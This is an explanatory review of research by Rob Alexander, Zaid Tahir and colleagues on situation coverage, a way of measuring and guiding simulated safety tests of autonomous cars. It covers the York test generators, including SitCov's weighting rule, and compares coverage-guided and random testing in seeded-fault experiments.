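# Situation coverage in simulated testing of autonomous cars: the work of Rob Alexander, Zaid Tahir and colleagues

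## What situation coverage is and why it was proposed

Situation coverage measures how thoroughly someone has tested an autonomous robot, such as a driverless car. The testers define a set of situations that the robot might meet, built from things like road layout, weather and other vehicles. This set is called the situation space, and a situation here means the starting configuration of a simulated test. Situation coverage is the share of the situation space that the tests have included.

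Rob Alexander, Heather Hawkins and Drew Rae proposed situation coverage in a 2015 University of York technical report, *Situation coverage*. Alexander and Hawkins were at York, and Rae was at Griffith University in Brisbane. Alexander later worked with Zaid Tahir, a safety researcher in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and Nawshin Mannan Proma, also of York, on software that uses the measure to choose tests for simulated cars.

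### Why developers test cars in simulation

In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) call testing on public roads "risky and costly". Road testing is also slow, because the events that matter most are rare. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. The company's cars travel millions of miles a week on roads, compared with tens of billions of miles in simulation.

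Regulators now expect simulated evidence too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual tools are credible. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that a standard for judging those tools followed in November.

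Even with a credible simulator, testers must choose which tests to run in it. Lesage and Alexander, who worked on a robot that shares its workspace with people, list this as a separate problem, since the number of possible configurations is effectively infinite. Counting miles does not solve it, because a simulator can produce any number of miles of dry, empty motorway. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) says simulated mileage has "no technical value" as a criterion, and asks for evidence that the simulation includes many road types, traffic conditions and kinds of weather. Sifakis thinks there are still no simple and relevant criteria for this for autonomous cars.

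### What a coverage criterion does

Software testers have long had such criteria for ordinary programs. The most basic is that at least one test executes each line of the source code. If the tests execute 900 lines out of 1,000, coverage is 90%, which is a measure of the test set. The testers, or a program that generates tests for them, can then aim new tests at the remaining 100 lines. They can stop when they reach full coverage, though whether they should depends on how good the criterion is.

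Stricter criteria exist. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, mandates one called MCDC, which concerns the logical conditions in the code. Alexander and colleagues had this kind of systematic testing in mind for robots, rather than the absolute completeness that is the aim of mathematical proof methods.

### Four kinds of coverage

The 2015 report opens with two stories about courier robots, and one shows what the existing criteria can miss. A robot is driving through a city on a cold day, scanning the road for ice. When cars collide ahead, it picks an escape route across the grass, expecting to skid to a halt just short of a large crowd of children. But snow covers the grass, and the robot keeps sliding towards the children with its wheels locked.

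Suppose a robot's software has code for dry, wet and icy weather but none for snow. Under *system coverage*, testers run the robot until every part of the software (such as each function or branch) has run at least once. Tests in dry, wet and icy weather may well achieve that, but they would not reveal the missing code for snow, because system coverage measures only how much of the existing code has run.

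*Requirements coverage* means testing until the robot has met every requirement on a written list. If snow is not on the list, nobody tests for it. A robot can therefore meet its whole specification even when the specification omits conditions that occur in the real world.

In *scenario coverage*, testers work through a representative set of event sequences, such as following a van and then overtaking it. Alexander and colleagues expect testers to pick rather few of these sequences and explore each one narrowly. They add that much of the interesting behaviour starts once the robot has left the planned course, as the courier did.

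To measure *situation coverage*, testers list features of the outside world, such as terrains, kinds of weather and other road users. They include snow, for example, even if the software has no code for it. They then check which of these features, and which combinations, the tests have included.

Situation coverage can only include a condition such as snow if somebody thinks of it. Proma and Alexander give a harder case in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (2023), where two people carry a large pane of glass down a corridor and a courier robot tries to drive between them. A situation space without panes of glass would miss this case, just as a list of requirements that omitted them would. The 2015 publication responds that enumerating situations prompts people to consider more cases, and that it defines tests so indirectly that testers are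 less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, make the modest claim that the analysts will make different mistakes, not fewer. The argument is plausible, but neither publication tests it.

Scenarios and situations can also seem hard to tell apart. Hawkins and Alexander distinguish them by defining a situation as a starting state plus rules for projecting what follows, without committing to one sequence of events. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, scored both kinds of coverage for simulated pedestrians crossing in front of a car, and found that the scenario scores added nothing to the situation scores. The study simulated only one straight road, 99 metres long, so it is weak evidence about driving in general.

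### A worked example: junctions and road users

To show that testers could compute such a measure, Alexander and colleagues use the example of a simulated car in a road network. Roads can have any length and meet at any angle, so the number of possible maps is practically infinite and a criterion of "all maps" is useless. They want a criterion that lets testers calculate the percentage covered and reach 100% with realistic effort.

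Their solution is to round the direction of every road at a junction to north, south, east or west. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. Leaving out the pattern with no roads gives 15 junction shapes: four dead ends, six ways for two roads to meet, four T-junctions and a crossroads. However, rounding merges two roads that leave a junction at nearly the same angle, and the map can lose routes that traffic would have used. For real work the authors would want at least eight directions and possibly sixteen, which by the same arithmetic would give 255 or 65,535 shapes.

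A second criterion requires the test car to interact with another car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle and a pedestrian. An encounter counts as an interaction only if the test car must act to avoid breaking a traffic rule with respect to that road user.

There are two ways to combine the criteria. The weaker way requires every junction shape and every type of road user to appear somewhere in the tests, which gives 15 + 4 = 19 requirements. Testers could meet them all by running every lorry, bicycle and pedestrian encounter at a single crossroads and only car encounters at the other 14 shapes. The stronger way requires every type of road user at every junction shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. Each combination, made up of one value from each factor, is called a cell.

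Testing can tick all 60 boxes and still miss a fault. Suppose the test car's software ignores the length and turning circle of lorries. A lorry enters the junction from the north while the test car enters from the east, and the test car times its turn to fit in with the lorry's. The lorry takes longer than expected to clear the junction and its rear wheels swing wide, so the two may collide. This can happen only if the lorry comes from a particular side and the speeds, timing and junction size all fit. The box records only the lorry and the junction shape, so a run in which the lorry arrives from another side and passes harmlessly also ticks it. None of the other 59 boxes requires the conditions for this collision either.

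Alexander and colleagues say this too. They claim that the criterion forces testers to run cases with *some* of the properties needed to expose the fault. Testers could add direction of approach and speed as factors, but each added factor multiplies the number of boxes.

### The uniformity hypothesis

When testers use one test to represent a whole box, they assume that the car will either succeed in every situation in the box or fail in every one. Any decision about what to count as "the same situation" depends on this assumption, called the uniformity hypothesis, which is false in the lorry example.

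Recent work gives some reason to doubt the uniformity hypothesis for real driving software. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined eight openly available autopilots for two kinds of consistency. An autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from some starting state should also complete it from any intermediate state along the way, and one that passes a hard test should also pass easier ones. Most of the eight did not satisfy these properties. Neither property is quite the uniformity hypothesis, but if a car can pass from one point on a path and fail from a point further along it, testers have little reason to group neighbouring starting positions together.

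### Scoring before the run or during it

Testers also have to decide when to tick a box. They can score a set of situations before running them, which the 2015 report calls "ahead-of-run" coverage. In the junction example, they would tick the box for lorries at T-junctions if the map had a T-junction and a lorry somewhere on it, even though the test car might never go near either. With "in-run" coverage, they tick the box only if the test car enters a T-junction and interacts with a lorry there during the run.

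In-run scoring is more informative, and the authors prefer it, but it is harder to do. Someone has to write a detector that recognises an interaction, and to fill a given box, a generator must predict from the starting configuration alone what will happen in the run. Where no direct method exists, the authors suggest search-based testing, in which an optimisation algorithm tries many candidates and keeps those that score well on a chosen measure.

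### The authors' reservations and replies

Alexander and colleagues devote much of their report to the risks of situation coverage. Their main worry is that a program that generates tests only to achieve coverage can meet the criterion with runs that each satisfy one requirement and are otherwise unchallenging. Situation coverage is especially vulnerable to this because it doesn't specify how long or demanding a single test should be. It is also unclear how much confidence a score below 100% deserves.

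So they recommend situation coverage only alongside other criteria. They point out that aviation already does this with MCDC. They call the rationale for trusting it "extremely flimsy", yet think DO-178C is justified in requiring it as one part of a broader safety effort. In *Situation hyperspace* (2020), a University of York blog post, Tahir likewise treats simulation as one part of the overall case for a car's safety, alongside formal analysis, closed-course trials and public road tests.

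A second, more fundamental reservation is that a criterion needs a theory that gives some reason to believe its way of dividing the world makes the uniformity hypothesis at least nearly true. The authors name possible grounds for such a theory, including records of what has caused problems for similar systems and an abstract model of how a robot works. They do not supply a theory for the junction example, so the 60 boxes should be read as an illustration.

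They also respond to two rival approaches. One is to search directly for difficult situations, but they argue that testers do not always know what is difficult, and that testers who did would nearly know where the bugs were. The other is to generate situations at random, on the grounds that whatever the generator misses is probably rare. They reply that every generator has biases and that estimates of rarity are partly wrong. To dismiss a situation as too rare to matter against a safety target of one in a million, testers might therefore need an estimate of one in a hundred million.

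Their last reply is that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it includes enough situations, and an explicit measure at least lets others inspect that claim. This is a good argument for measuring situation coverage, but it gives much less support to the idea that *raising* the measure will reveal more faults, which has to be tested by experiment. They predicted that testing guided by situation coverage would be a cost-effective way to find faults, particularly faults in the specification of how the vehicle should behave. To check this, they proposed deliberately putting faults into the software and counting how many the tests reveal. They also set a minimum standard, which is that a criterion should at least find bugs that other methods might have found, at about the same cost. A criterion that fails this standard is worse than the alternatives, which include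 using no criterion at all.

### How common the idea was by 2019

In *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* ("V&V" stands for verification and validation), Tahir and Alexander (2020) surveyed other researchers' work. They searched five databases for work from the previous decade, up to August 2019, and collected 125 publications. They kept 89 after screening titles and abstracts, then read those in full and found 26 that used some form of coverage.

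Twelve of those 26 used requirements coverage, eight used scenario coverage and six used situation coverage. To increase coverage, 12 used pseudorandom generation, 10 used search-based testing, three used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and one used high throughput testing. All but three worked only in simulation.

These counts are rough. Tahir and Alexander inferred the coverage criterion for 12 of the 26 publications, whose authors had not named one. They also included work on other autonomous systems, such as a thesis on docking spacecraft. They counted the 2015 report among the 26, under pseudorandom generation, although it contains no experiment.

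Some of the gaps they named were practical. Researchers used different words for the same procedures, had tried few techniques for raising coverage, and seldom tested on hardware, which can expose faults that a simple simulation cannot. They also scored the 26 publications for quality and gave lower marks for discussion of limitations, rigour of evaluation and practical applicability.

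## How the car test generators work and what they count as covered

To find out whether coverage-guided tests reveal more faults, the York researchers needed software to produce many situations. Alexander had already worked on this problem with James Arnold of BAE Systems Detica. In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation* (2013), they pointed out that an engineer who builds a situation by hand must list the position, heading and plan of every vehicle in it, which may take weeks for a complex situation. They borrowed a technique from video games, in which a program builds the scenery from random numbers. Their tool turned random noise into a map of open and blocked ground, placed a robot and up to five others on it, and gave each a random route. They ran 500 of these situations and ranked them by how dangerously the robot behaved.

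Arnold and Alexander mentioned measuring "situation coverage" but did not attempt it, so their generator could keep producing nearly the same situation. The two later generators for cars record what they have already produced and use that record to choose the next test. But they keep very different records, so a high coverage score means something different for each generator.

### Hawkins and Alexander's map filter

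Hawkins and Alexander wrote their simulation with MASON, a Java library for simulating many independent agents, because they wanted control over how it worked. Each situation is a map of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends, with both parked and moving cars on the roads. The test car has to find its way to a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or straying into the other lane.

The program builds each map at random. It sets the number of junctions, joins them with roads, and then places the cars and the target, subject to rules such as a minimum distance between junctions. If it can't find a permitted place for an item within a limited number of tries, it leaves that item out.

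A number called the external seed fixes all these choices, so anyone who has it can rebuild the map. A separate internal seed fixes the random choices during the run, such as which way the test car first turns at a new junction, so runs on the same map can differ if the internal seed changes. The situation includes only what the external seed fixes.

To decide whether a map is new, the program measures three distances on it:

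- from the target back to the previous junction, so that the car sometimes meets the target just after a turn and sometimes in ordinary driving
- from the target to the nearest obstacle, so that the target is sometimes hemmed in and sometimes on open road
- from the test car's start to the target, so that some journeys are short and others long

Hawkins and Alexander divide each distance into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. They call the choice of six arbitrary. For example, a map whose target is just past a junction (level 0), far from any obstacle (level 5) and a medium-length journey from the start (level 3) belongs in cell 0-5-3. If that cell is empty, the program runs the map in simulation and marks the cell as filled. If an earlier map has filled it, the program discards the new map and makes another. It stops after a preset number of maps. Engineers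 who verify computer hardware commonly use the same technique.

The program makes maps at random and discards most of them. Hawkins and Alexander considered going through the 216 cells in order and building a map for each, but judged such a builder "very difficult" to write. The three distances are easy to measure on a finished map, but it is hard to build a map to match given distances. All three involve the target, so moving it closer to a junction will usually change its distance from the start and from the nearest parked car as well. Moving those to compensate may break one of the placement rules. Filtering random maps avoids this problem, and the method makes sense as long as making and measuring a map takes much less computation than simulating it.

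In the main experiment, the program made 20,000 maps in each repetition but filled only about 170 cells on average, so it discarded more than 99% of the maps. About 46 cells stayed empty. Filtering can't show whether maps for those cells are rare or whether the program could never produce them.

A bigger weakness is the choice of distances. Hawkins and Alexander say they picked them mostly because they were easy to think of and to implement. Many different maps fit any one cell. One might have three junctions and light traffic and another a dozen junctions and many oncoming cars, but the program runs only the first one it makes. Testers who treat that map as a fair sample of its cell have to apply the uniformity hypothesis to everything about a map except three distances. Hawkins and Alexander concede that the distances are "quite indirect", but they expected them to produce varied maps,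 particularly at the extremes.

### SitCov's junction and weather

Tahir and Alexander wanted to test a car that drives by camera, so they needed a simulator that could produce realistic images of the road. They tried two commercial products, MATLAB's Automated Driving Toolbox and CarMaker, before choosing CARLA, which is open-source and has 3D graphics and more realistic physics. Their generator, SitCov, runs on CARLA.

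Every SitCov test takes place at a T-junction, so SitCov doesn't generate road maps. Tahir and Alexander chose this layout for its high accident rate, citing a thesis for the figure that 30% of all road accidents happen at intersections. The test car meets one other vehicle. Each starts on one of the three legs and leaves by another, which gives six possible routes. SitCov uses only pairs of routes that conflict, for example when one vehicle turns left across the path of the other, or when both head for the same leg. There are six such pairs, and the test car can take either route in each, so there are 12 conflict situations.

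The other eight factors describe the road and the weather:

- road friction
- fog density
- fog distance
- precipitation
- precipitation deposits, meaning water lying on the road
- cloudiness
- wind intensity
- wetness

Tahir and Alexander divide each of these into six bins. For friction, the bins run from 0.1 to 1.

SitCov chooses a bin for each factor separately. The rule Tahir and Alexander describe therefore allows physically odd combinations, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky or a soaked road with full grip, and these count towards coverage like any others. In the 2020 University of York post, Tahir had wanted a situation space in which the generator could find "valid real-world situations".

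### One test from start to finish

One of the runs that Tahir and Alexander illustrate takes place in heavy rain and fog. Before the run starts, SitCov makes nine draws, one for the conflict situation and one for each of the eight road and weather factors. It then sets the weather in CARLA to match and places the two vehicles on different legs of the junction, so that they should meet at a chosen point.

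As the vehicles approach the junction, the test car's software searches the dashboard camera's pictures for the other vehicle and should brake if that vehicle appears too close. In the rain and fog, the software recognises it too late and the vehicles collide. SitCov records a failure and adds one to the count of each of the nine bins it used. The new counts affect the draws for the next run.

The counts would have gone up by the same amount if the car had stopped in time, as it does in a sunny run that Tahir and Alexander also show. In a third run, the other vehicle suddenly turns into the test car, and they consider the accident unavoidable. SitCov records that as a failure too. It uses only the counts, not these outcomes, to choose the next situation.

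### The weighting rule

SitCov chooses bins by a weighted random draw, in which less-used bins are more likely to come up. Tahir and Alexander preferred this to strict rotation because it leaves some room for exploration. Rotation would also have always combined the heaviest rain with the same fog and the same wind if all eight road and weather factors stepped through their six bins together.

They describe the rule in words, without a formula. For each factor, SitCov takes these steps:

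1. It counts how often it has used each bin.
2. It applies the softmax function to the counts. This means raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each count and dividing each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. It inverts the shares, so that heavily used bins get low values.
4. It normalises the inverted values, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws a bin at random, using these values as the chances.

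The third step is ambiguous because inverting a share *p* could mean taking 1/*p* or 1 − *p*. Both favour neglected bins, but by very different amounts.

Suppose SitCov has used the six rain bins 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 times in nine runs. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 20.1, 7.4, 7.4, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 41.3. The most used bin has a share of 48.6% (20.1/41.3), and the unused bin has 2.4% (1/41.3).

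With weights of 1/*p*, the unused bin gets 41.3 out of a total of about 84.9 for all six bins, so its chance of coming up next is about 49%. With weights of 1 − *p*, it gets 0.976 out of a total of 5, so its chance is about 20%.

| Rain bin | Uses so far | Softmax share *p* | Next chance with 1/*p* | Next chance with 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 48.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| B | 2 | 17.9% | 6.6% | 16.4% |
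| C | 2 | 17.9% | 6.6% | 16.4% |
| D | 1 | 6.6% | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| E | 1 | 6.6% | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| F | 0 | 2.4% | 48.6% | 19.5% |

An ordinary random draw would give every bin a 16.7% chance. So 1/*p* strongly favours the unused bin, while 1 − *p* barely favours it and mainly holds back the most used one. The difference grows as the counts spread out. With counts of 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, the 1 − *p* rule gives the unused bin a 20.0% chance and each bin with five uses 19.9%. With six bins, no bin can get more than 20% under that rule. With 1/*p*, every extra use divides a bin's weight by *e*, so the unused bin would be about 148 times as likely to be picked as one with five uses.

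Proma and Alexander, who later rebuilt SitCov, say only that less-used bins have a higher probability, which is true of both versions. The counts that Tahir and Alexander published suggest that SitCov used 1 − *p*. Over 100 runs, it used each of the 12 conflict situations between 6 and 12 times. With 1/*p*, a situation with 6 uses would have been about 400 times as likely to come up next as one with 12, so a gap that wide should hardly ever occur. But Tahir and Alexander ran the 100 tests as five sets of 20, each with a new random seed, and if the counts restarted with each set, 1/*p* could also have produced the gap.

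Their random generator was much less even, using each conflict situation between 1 and 18 times. A standard chi-squared test suggests that this difference may owe as much to an unusually uneven set of random tests as to SitCov's weighting rule. In 100 random draws from 12 equally likely situations, the counts would be at least as even as SitCov's about one time in six, and as uneven as the random generator's less than one time in a thousand.

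### Bins and combinations

SitCov tries to even out how often it uses each of 60 bins, of which 48 (8 × 6) are for road and weather and 12 are for conflict situations. Each run uses nine bins. In principle, 12 well-chosen runs could include all 60, and a tester could then report full coverage.

The bins can combine in 6⁸ × 12 = 20,155,392 ways. A hundred runs can cover every bin but reach at most 100 of these combinations, or about 0.0005%. At the speed Tahir and Alexander report, about 30 minutes for 20 runs, running every combination once would take their computer more than 50 years. Many combinations surely differ in ways that don't matter to the car, and some are physically odd, so running all 20 million shouldn't be the goal.

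The gap matters when a failure needs several conditions at once. Suppose the test car fails to detect the other vehicle only when turning left across its path in the heaviest rain and the thickest fog. SitCov can test each of these conditions many times without ever combining all three. If the draws are roughly even and independent, a set of 100 runs has about a one in four chance of missing a particular pairing of a weather bin with a conflict situation, and about a four in five chance of missing a particular trio of two weather bins and a conflict situation. SitCov's weighting doesn't correct this, because it doesn't track pairs or trios.

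Testers can also take a middle course and require every combination of two or three elements, rather than every full cell. Alexander and colleagues listed this option too in 2015. SitCov's factors give 1,584 pairs. Covering them all would take at least 72 runs, because the 12 conflict situations can combine with the six bins of any one weather factor in 72 ways. In practice it might take more than 100 runs, but that is far more realistic than covering 20 million cells. Tahir and Alexander call their method "pairwise testing", meaning that two vehicles meet in each test. Software testers normally use the term for covering pairs of values.

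Hawkins and Alexander's filter counts full combinations of levels, or cells, whereas SitCov counts each level separately. If the filter did the same, it would have only 18 levels to count, and six suitable maps could cover them all. Because it counts cells, it continues to accept maps that add new combinations, such as a long journey with a target just past a junction and an obstacle close by. This works only because the space is so small. In SitCov's space, 100 random tests would almost certainly land in 100 different cells, so a filter that accepts only tests in empty cells would accept every one, and the result would be ordinary random generation. In its smaller space, the 2019 tool can cover about 80% of the cells, but those cells are defined by three indirect distances and don't include weather or who has to give way to whom.

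Both generators also award coverage before the run, based only on the starting configuration, whatever the car then encounters. Alexander and colleagues had suggested a compromise between this and scoring during the run, which was to choose starting configurations that make a particular encounter very likely, such as a parked car in the lane the robot would naturally take.

SitCov comes fairly close to that, since it sends the two vehicles towards the same point. The 2019 maps leave much more to chance. The test car's route is partly random, so it may not have to overtake a parked car even on a map full of them, but the map still fills its cell.

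## Whether coverage-guided tests found more faults than random tests

The York researchers compared coverage-guided generation with random generation in three experiments on simulated cars. As the 2015 report had proposed, they deliberately put faults, called seeded faults, into the car's software and counted how often each kind of test revealed them. In all three experiments, random generation revealed every seeded fault that coverage guidance did.

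### Seven faults on random road maps

Hawkins and Alexander programmed a simple rule-based test car for their 2019 experiment. It follows road markings with a simulated camera and detects obstacles with a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It can't detect what is behind a parked car, so it guesses whether another car is there. It also predicts the paths of oncoming cars.

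They wrote 20 faults and used the seven that were easiest to trigger. Two of these slightly misplace the point the car steers towards. Three weaken the search for road markings by halving its range, halving its resolution or removing half of the arc the car scans. The other two affect only overtaking. One stops the car turning towards its steering point, and the other makes it look for obstacles only in the direction it is facing, not the direction it is about to take.

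A fault counted as found if the faulty code ran and the car had an accident in the same run. Accidents included leaving the road and straying into the other lane.

In each of five repetitions, Hawkins and Alexander ran every map that passed the coverage filter, once with each fault. They then used the random generator for the same amount of computing time, running every map it made.

| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
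|---|---|---|
| Maps run per repetition | about 170 | 218 |
| Situation coverage | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps revealing all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

Both methods found every fault, although coverage guidance achieved more than twice the coverage of random generation. Coverage-guided maps revealed slightly more faults on average, but the random generator ran more maps in the same time, and the experiment was meant to compare the methods at equal computing effort. Multiplying the number of maps by the average faults per map gives about 860 fault-revealing runs for coverage guidance and about 980 for random generation.

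More than half of the gain per map came from the two overtaking faults. Coverage-guided runs revealed each of them 16 percentage points more often than random runs, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five faults. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because some of their cells require a long journey, and a car that drives further is more likely to have to overtake. If they are right, testers could get much of the same benefit by placing the target further away, without measuring coverage.

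They also checked whether higher coverage went with more faults found. They ran the coverage-guided generator with between 200 and 2,500 candidate maps, which gave coverage levels from 38% to 68%, and compared coverage with the percentage of runs that found a fault. The link was weak, with differences in coverage accounting for only 17% of the variation in that percentage (r² = 0.17). But the percentage can stay flat while the number of different faults found rises, and that number had little room to rise because the seven faults were easy to find.

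### Three detector settings at a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander presented their experiment with SitCov in 2021 and published it in 2022. They would have liked to test a manufacturer's driving software, which would seldom crash without a seeded fault, but they didn't expect to get any. They built their own test car instead. Code that came with CARLA plans its route and controls its steering and speed. A neural network that had already learned from 350,000 images looks for the other vehicle in the dashboard camera's pictures. The car makes an emergency stop if the detected vehicle passes three checks:

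- The network is confident enough that it is a vehicle.
- It is close enough to the centre of the picture.
- It appears near enough, judging by how much of the picture it fills.

Each seeded fault makes one of these checks too strict, so the car brakes too late or not at all. Proma and Alexander list the settings for these faults, along with the milder faults they used in 2023, and give the distances in metres.

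| Setting | Normal | 2022 fault | 2023 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the picture that counts | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance for braking | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In 2022, Tahir and Alexander ran 100 tests from each generator without a seeded fault, then reran the same starting configurations with each fault. The table shows how many runs in each set of 100 ended in a collision.

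| Generator | No fault | Confidence fault | Centring fault | Distance fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| SitCov | 30 | 58 | 51 | 37 |

The 30 collisions without a seeded fault are background failures. Some come from weaknesses in the car's simple software, and others are accidents that the car could not have avoided. To allow for them, Tahir and Alexander subtract 30 from each of the other counts and call the result the number of times the fault was "triggered". By this measure, random generation triggered the confidence fault 39 times and SitCov triggered it 28 times. The corresponding counts are 24 and 21 for the centring fault, and 10 and 7 for the distance fault.

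These figures count extra collisions, not faults discovered. Once a developer has traced one collision to the confidence setting, another 27 or 38 collisions with the same cause add very little information. Every fault raised the number of collisions with both generators, so neither generator revealed a fault that the other missed.

Extra collisions make a fault easier to notice among the background failures, so a rise from 30 to 69 is harder to overlook than a rise from 30 to 37. But a developer looking for an unknown fault has no fault-free version of the software to compare with, and so can't subtract the background failures from the total.

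The subtraction also hides collisions that disappeared. With the distance fault, SitCov's total rose by seven, but at one of the 12 conflict situations, collisions fell from six to three in the same eight tests. So at least 10 tests must have changed from safe to collision, and at least three from collision to safe. A car that brakes later may sometimes clear the junction before the other vehicle arrives.

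The simulator may also have changed some results. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated identical CARLA runs and found that vehicles and pedestrians strayed up to 59 cm from their average paths. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 CARLA tests ten times each without changing anything, and 43.6% of the tests gave inconsistent results. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable outcomes. Those tests used a different driving system and more traffic than SitCov's two vehicles, so the percentage may not apply to SitCov. But Tahir and Alexander ran each test only once with each fault, so they couldn't tell a fault's effect from the simulator's variation.

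### A second attempt with subtler faults

Proma and Alexander suspected that the 2022 faults were so crude that either method would find them easily. They predicted that coverage guidance would do better than random generation when the faults were harder to find. They tested this by running their rebuilt version of SitCov with the milder settings.

Contrary to the prediction, random generation again revealed the faults better overall, although the two methods were about equal on the centring fault. With the distance fault, SitCov's tests produced only 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. The 2022 method of subtraction would therefore give a negative number for how often the fault was triggered.

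Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may explain this. Chance could also explain it. If the car crashes in 30% of tests even with the milder distance setting, 100 tests will produce 27 or fewer collisions about three times in ten.

They also ran both methods three times without a seeded fault. The methods produced similar numbers of failures in two of these comparisons, but random generation produced many more in the other. The methods' failure counts can therefore differ even without a seeded fault.

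The two SitCov papers, both co-written by Alexander, describe the results in the 2022 table differently. Tahir and Alexander call the methods' ability to reveal faults "more or less the same", while Proma and Alexander say that random generation performed better. Neither paper reports a significance test. If the runs are treated as independent, the largest gap, 69 against 58, is about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two. The gaps for the other two faults are each less than half a standard error. All three gaps favour random generation, but they come from the same two sets of 100 situations, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. Tahir and Alexander's description fits the table better.

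Proma and Alexander attribute the odd fault-free comparison to random generation's uneven mix of situations. An uneven mix of junction situations explains very little of the 2022 gap. If the car had crashed as often in each conflict situation as it did in SitCov's tests, the random generator's mix would have produced about 59 collisions with the confidence fault. It produced 69, and the other 10 must come from differences in the weather, variation in the simulator or chance.

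### Why coverage made so little difference

Hawkins and Alexander think their faults were too easy to detect, which left little room to improve on random testing. They chose easy faults because about a third of their runs included an accident even without a seeded fault, so they would not have noticed a fault that only occasionally caused another. They therefore left out 13 of their 20 faults, probably including the most useful ones for evaluating coverage.

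Background failures also produced false finds. If faulty code ran harmlessly and the car then had an unrelated accident, the fault still counted as found. If all seven faults had been harmless but their code had run every time, about 2.3 of them (a third of seven) would have counted as found on an average map. Longer journeys give a car more time to have an unrelated accident, so false finds may explain part of coverage guidance's small lead per map.

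The 2023 experiment kept the background failures and made the faults milder, so the faults' effects were harder to detect. Situation coverage should be good at finding faults that appear only in particular situations, such as the lorry fault in the 2015 report. The milder faults were not of this kind, because a confidence setting that is slightly too strict can have an effect at any junction, though bad weather makes the effect worse.

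Hawkins and Alexander had recommended testing with faults that depend on several properties of a situation or on a specific sequence of events, in more mature software with fewer background failures. Neither later experiment used such faults or such software. SitCov might not have done better even if they had, because it doesn't track which combinations it has tested.

The number of runs was also small. If the true collision rates were 69% and 58%, an experiment would need about 300 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the speed Tahir and Alexander report, those runs would take about seven and a half hours per method for each fault.

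More runs would not remove every problem with counting failures. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) compared two versions of random testing on five combinations of simulator and driving system, three of which used CARLA. One version ran each test once, and the other ran each test several times and kept the worst result. Repeating the tests revealed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the combination. They conclude that the number of failing tests may be an unreliable way to compare testing methods.

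The random tests in the 2019 experiment were spread unevenly, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain why coverage guidance found no more faults. If the 218 random maps had been equally likely to land in any of the 216 cells, they would have filled about 64% of them, but they filled only 36%. The coverage-guided tests therefore used a very different mix of maps but found the same faults. This suggests that the three distances have little to do with what makes the car fail, apart from the effect of longer journeys.

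The explanation fits SitCov better. A hundred random tests have about a 0.2% chance of missing at least one of the 12 conflict situations, and an even smaller chance of missing a bin of any one weather factor. The random generator in 2022 used all 12 situations. The experiment therefore compared two test sets that both covered practically every bin, so it could show only whether repeating the bins more evenly helps.

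*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) reports that selecting risky situations, instead of raising coverage, did much better than random generation on simulated drones.

### Whether even sampling gives better failure rates

Tahir and Alexander also argue that, even if SitCov reveals no more faults than random generation, it gives more reliable failure rates for individual situations because it tests them all a similar number of times. In 100 runs, random generation might test one of the 12 conflict situations only once.

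Something like this happened in their own experiment. The random generator tested one conflict situation only once, and the car crashed, which gives a failure rate of 100%. SitCov tested the same situation eight times and the car crashed six times, which is clearly better evidence of the failure rate.

The evidence is still weak, because 100 runs divided among 12 conflict situations gives only about eight each. With six collisions in eight runs, a standard 95% interval for the collision rate is roughly 40% to 90%. This is enough to separate very dangerous situations from fairly safe ones, but not to rank situations that are closer in risk.

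Without a seeded fault, four conflict situations accounted for 27 of SitCov's 30 collisions, while the car passed all 12 of SitCov's tests in another situation. The same four accounted for 26 of the 30 collisions in the random tests. A developer would therefore have learned much the same about the car's weaknesses from either set. But the random generator tested one of those four situations only three times and another only once.

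Even a well-tested situation can give an unstable crash rate. In one conflict situation, the car with the confidence fault crashed in 4 of 11 SitCov tests (36%) and 11 of 13 random tests (85%). This was one of the widest gaps among the 12, so some of it is probably due to chance.

The weather may also account for some of it. Tahir and Alexander found that collisions became more common as water on the road increased, which they attributed to noise in the camera images. They analysed each factor separately and left interactions to later work. The failure rate for a conflict situation is therefore an average over whatever weather the generator happened to produce in those few tests.

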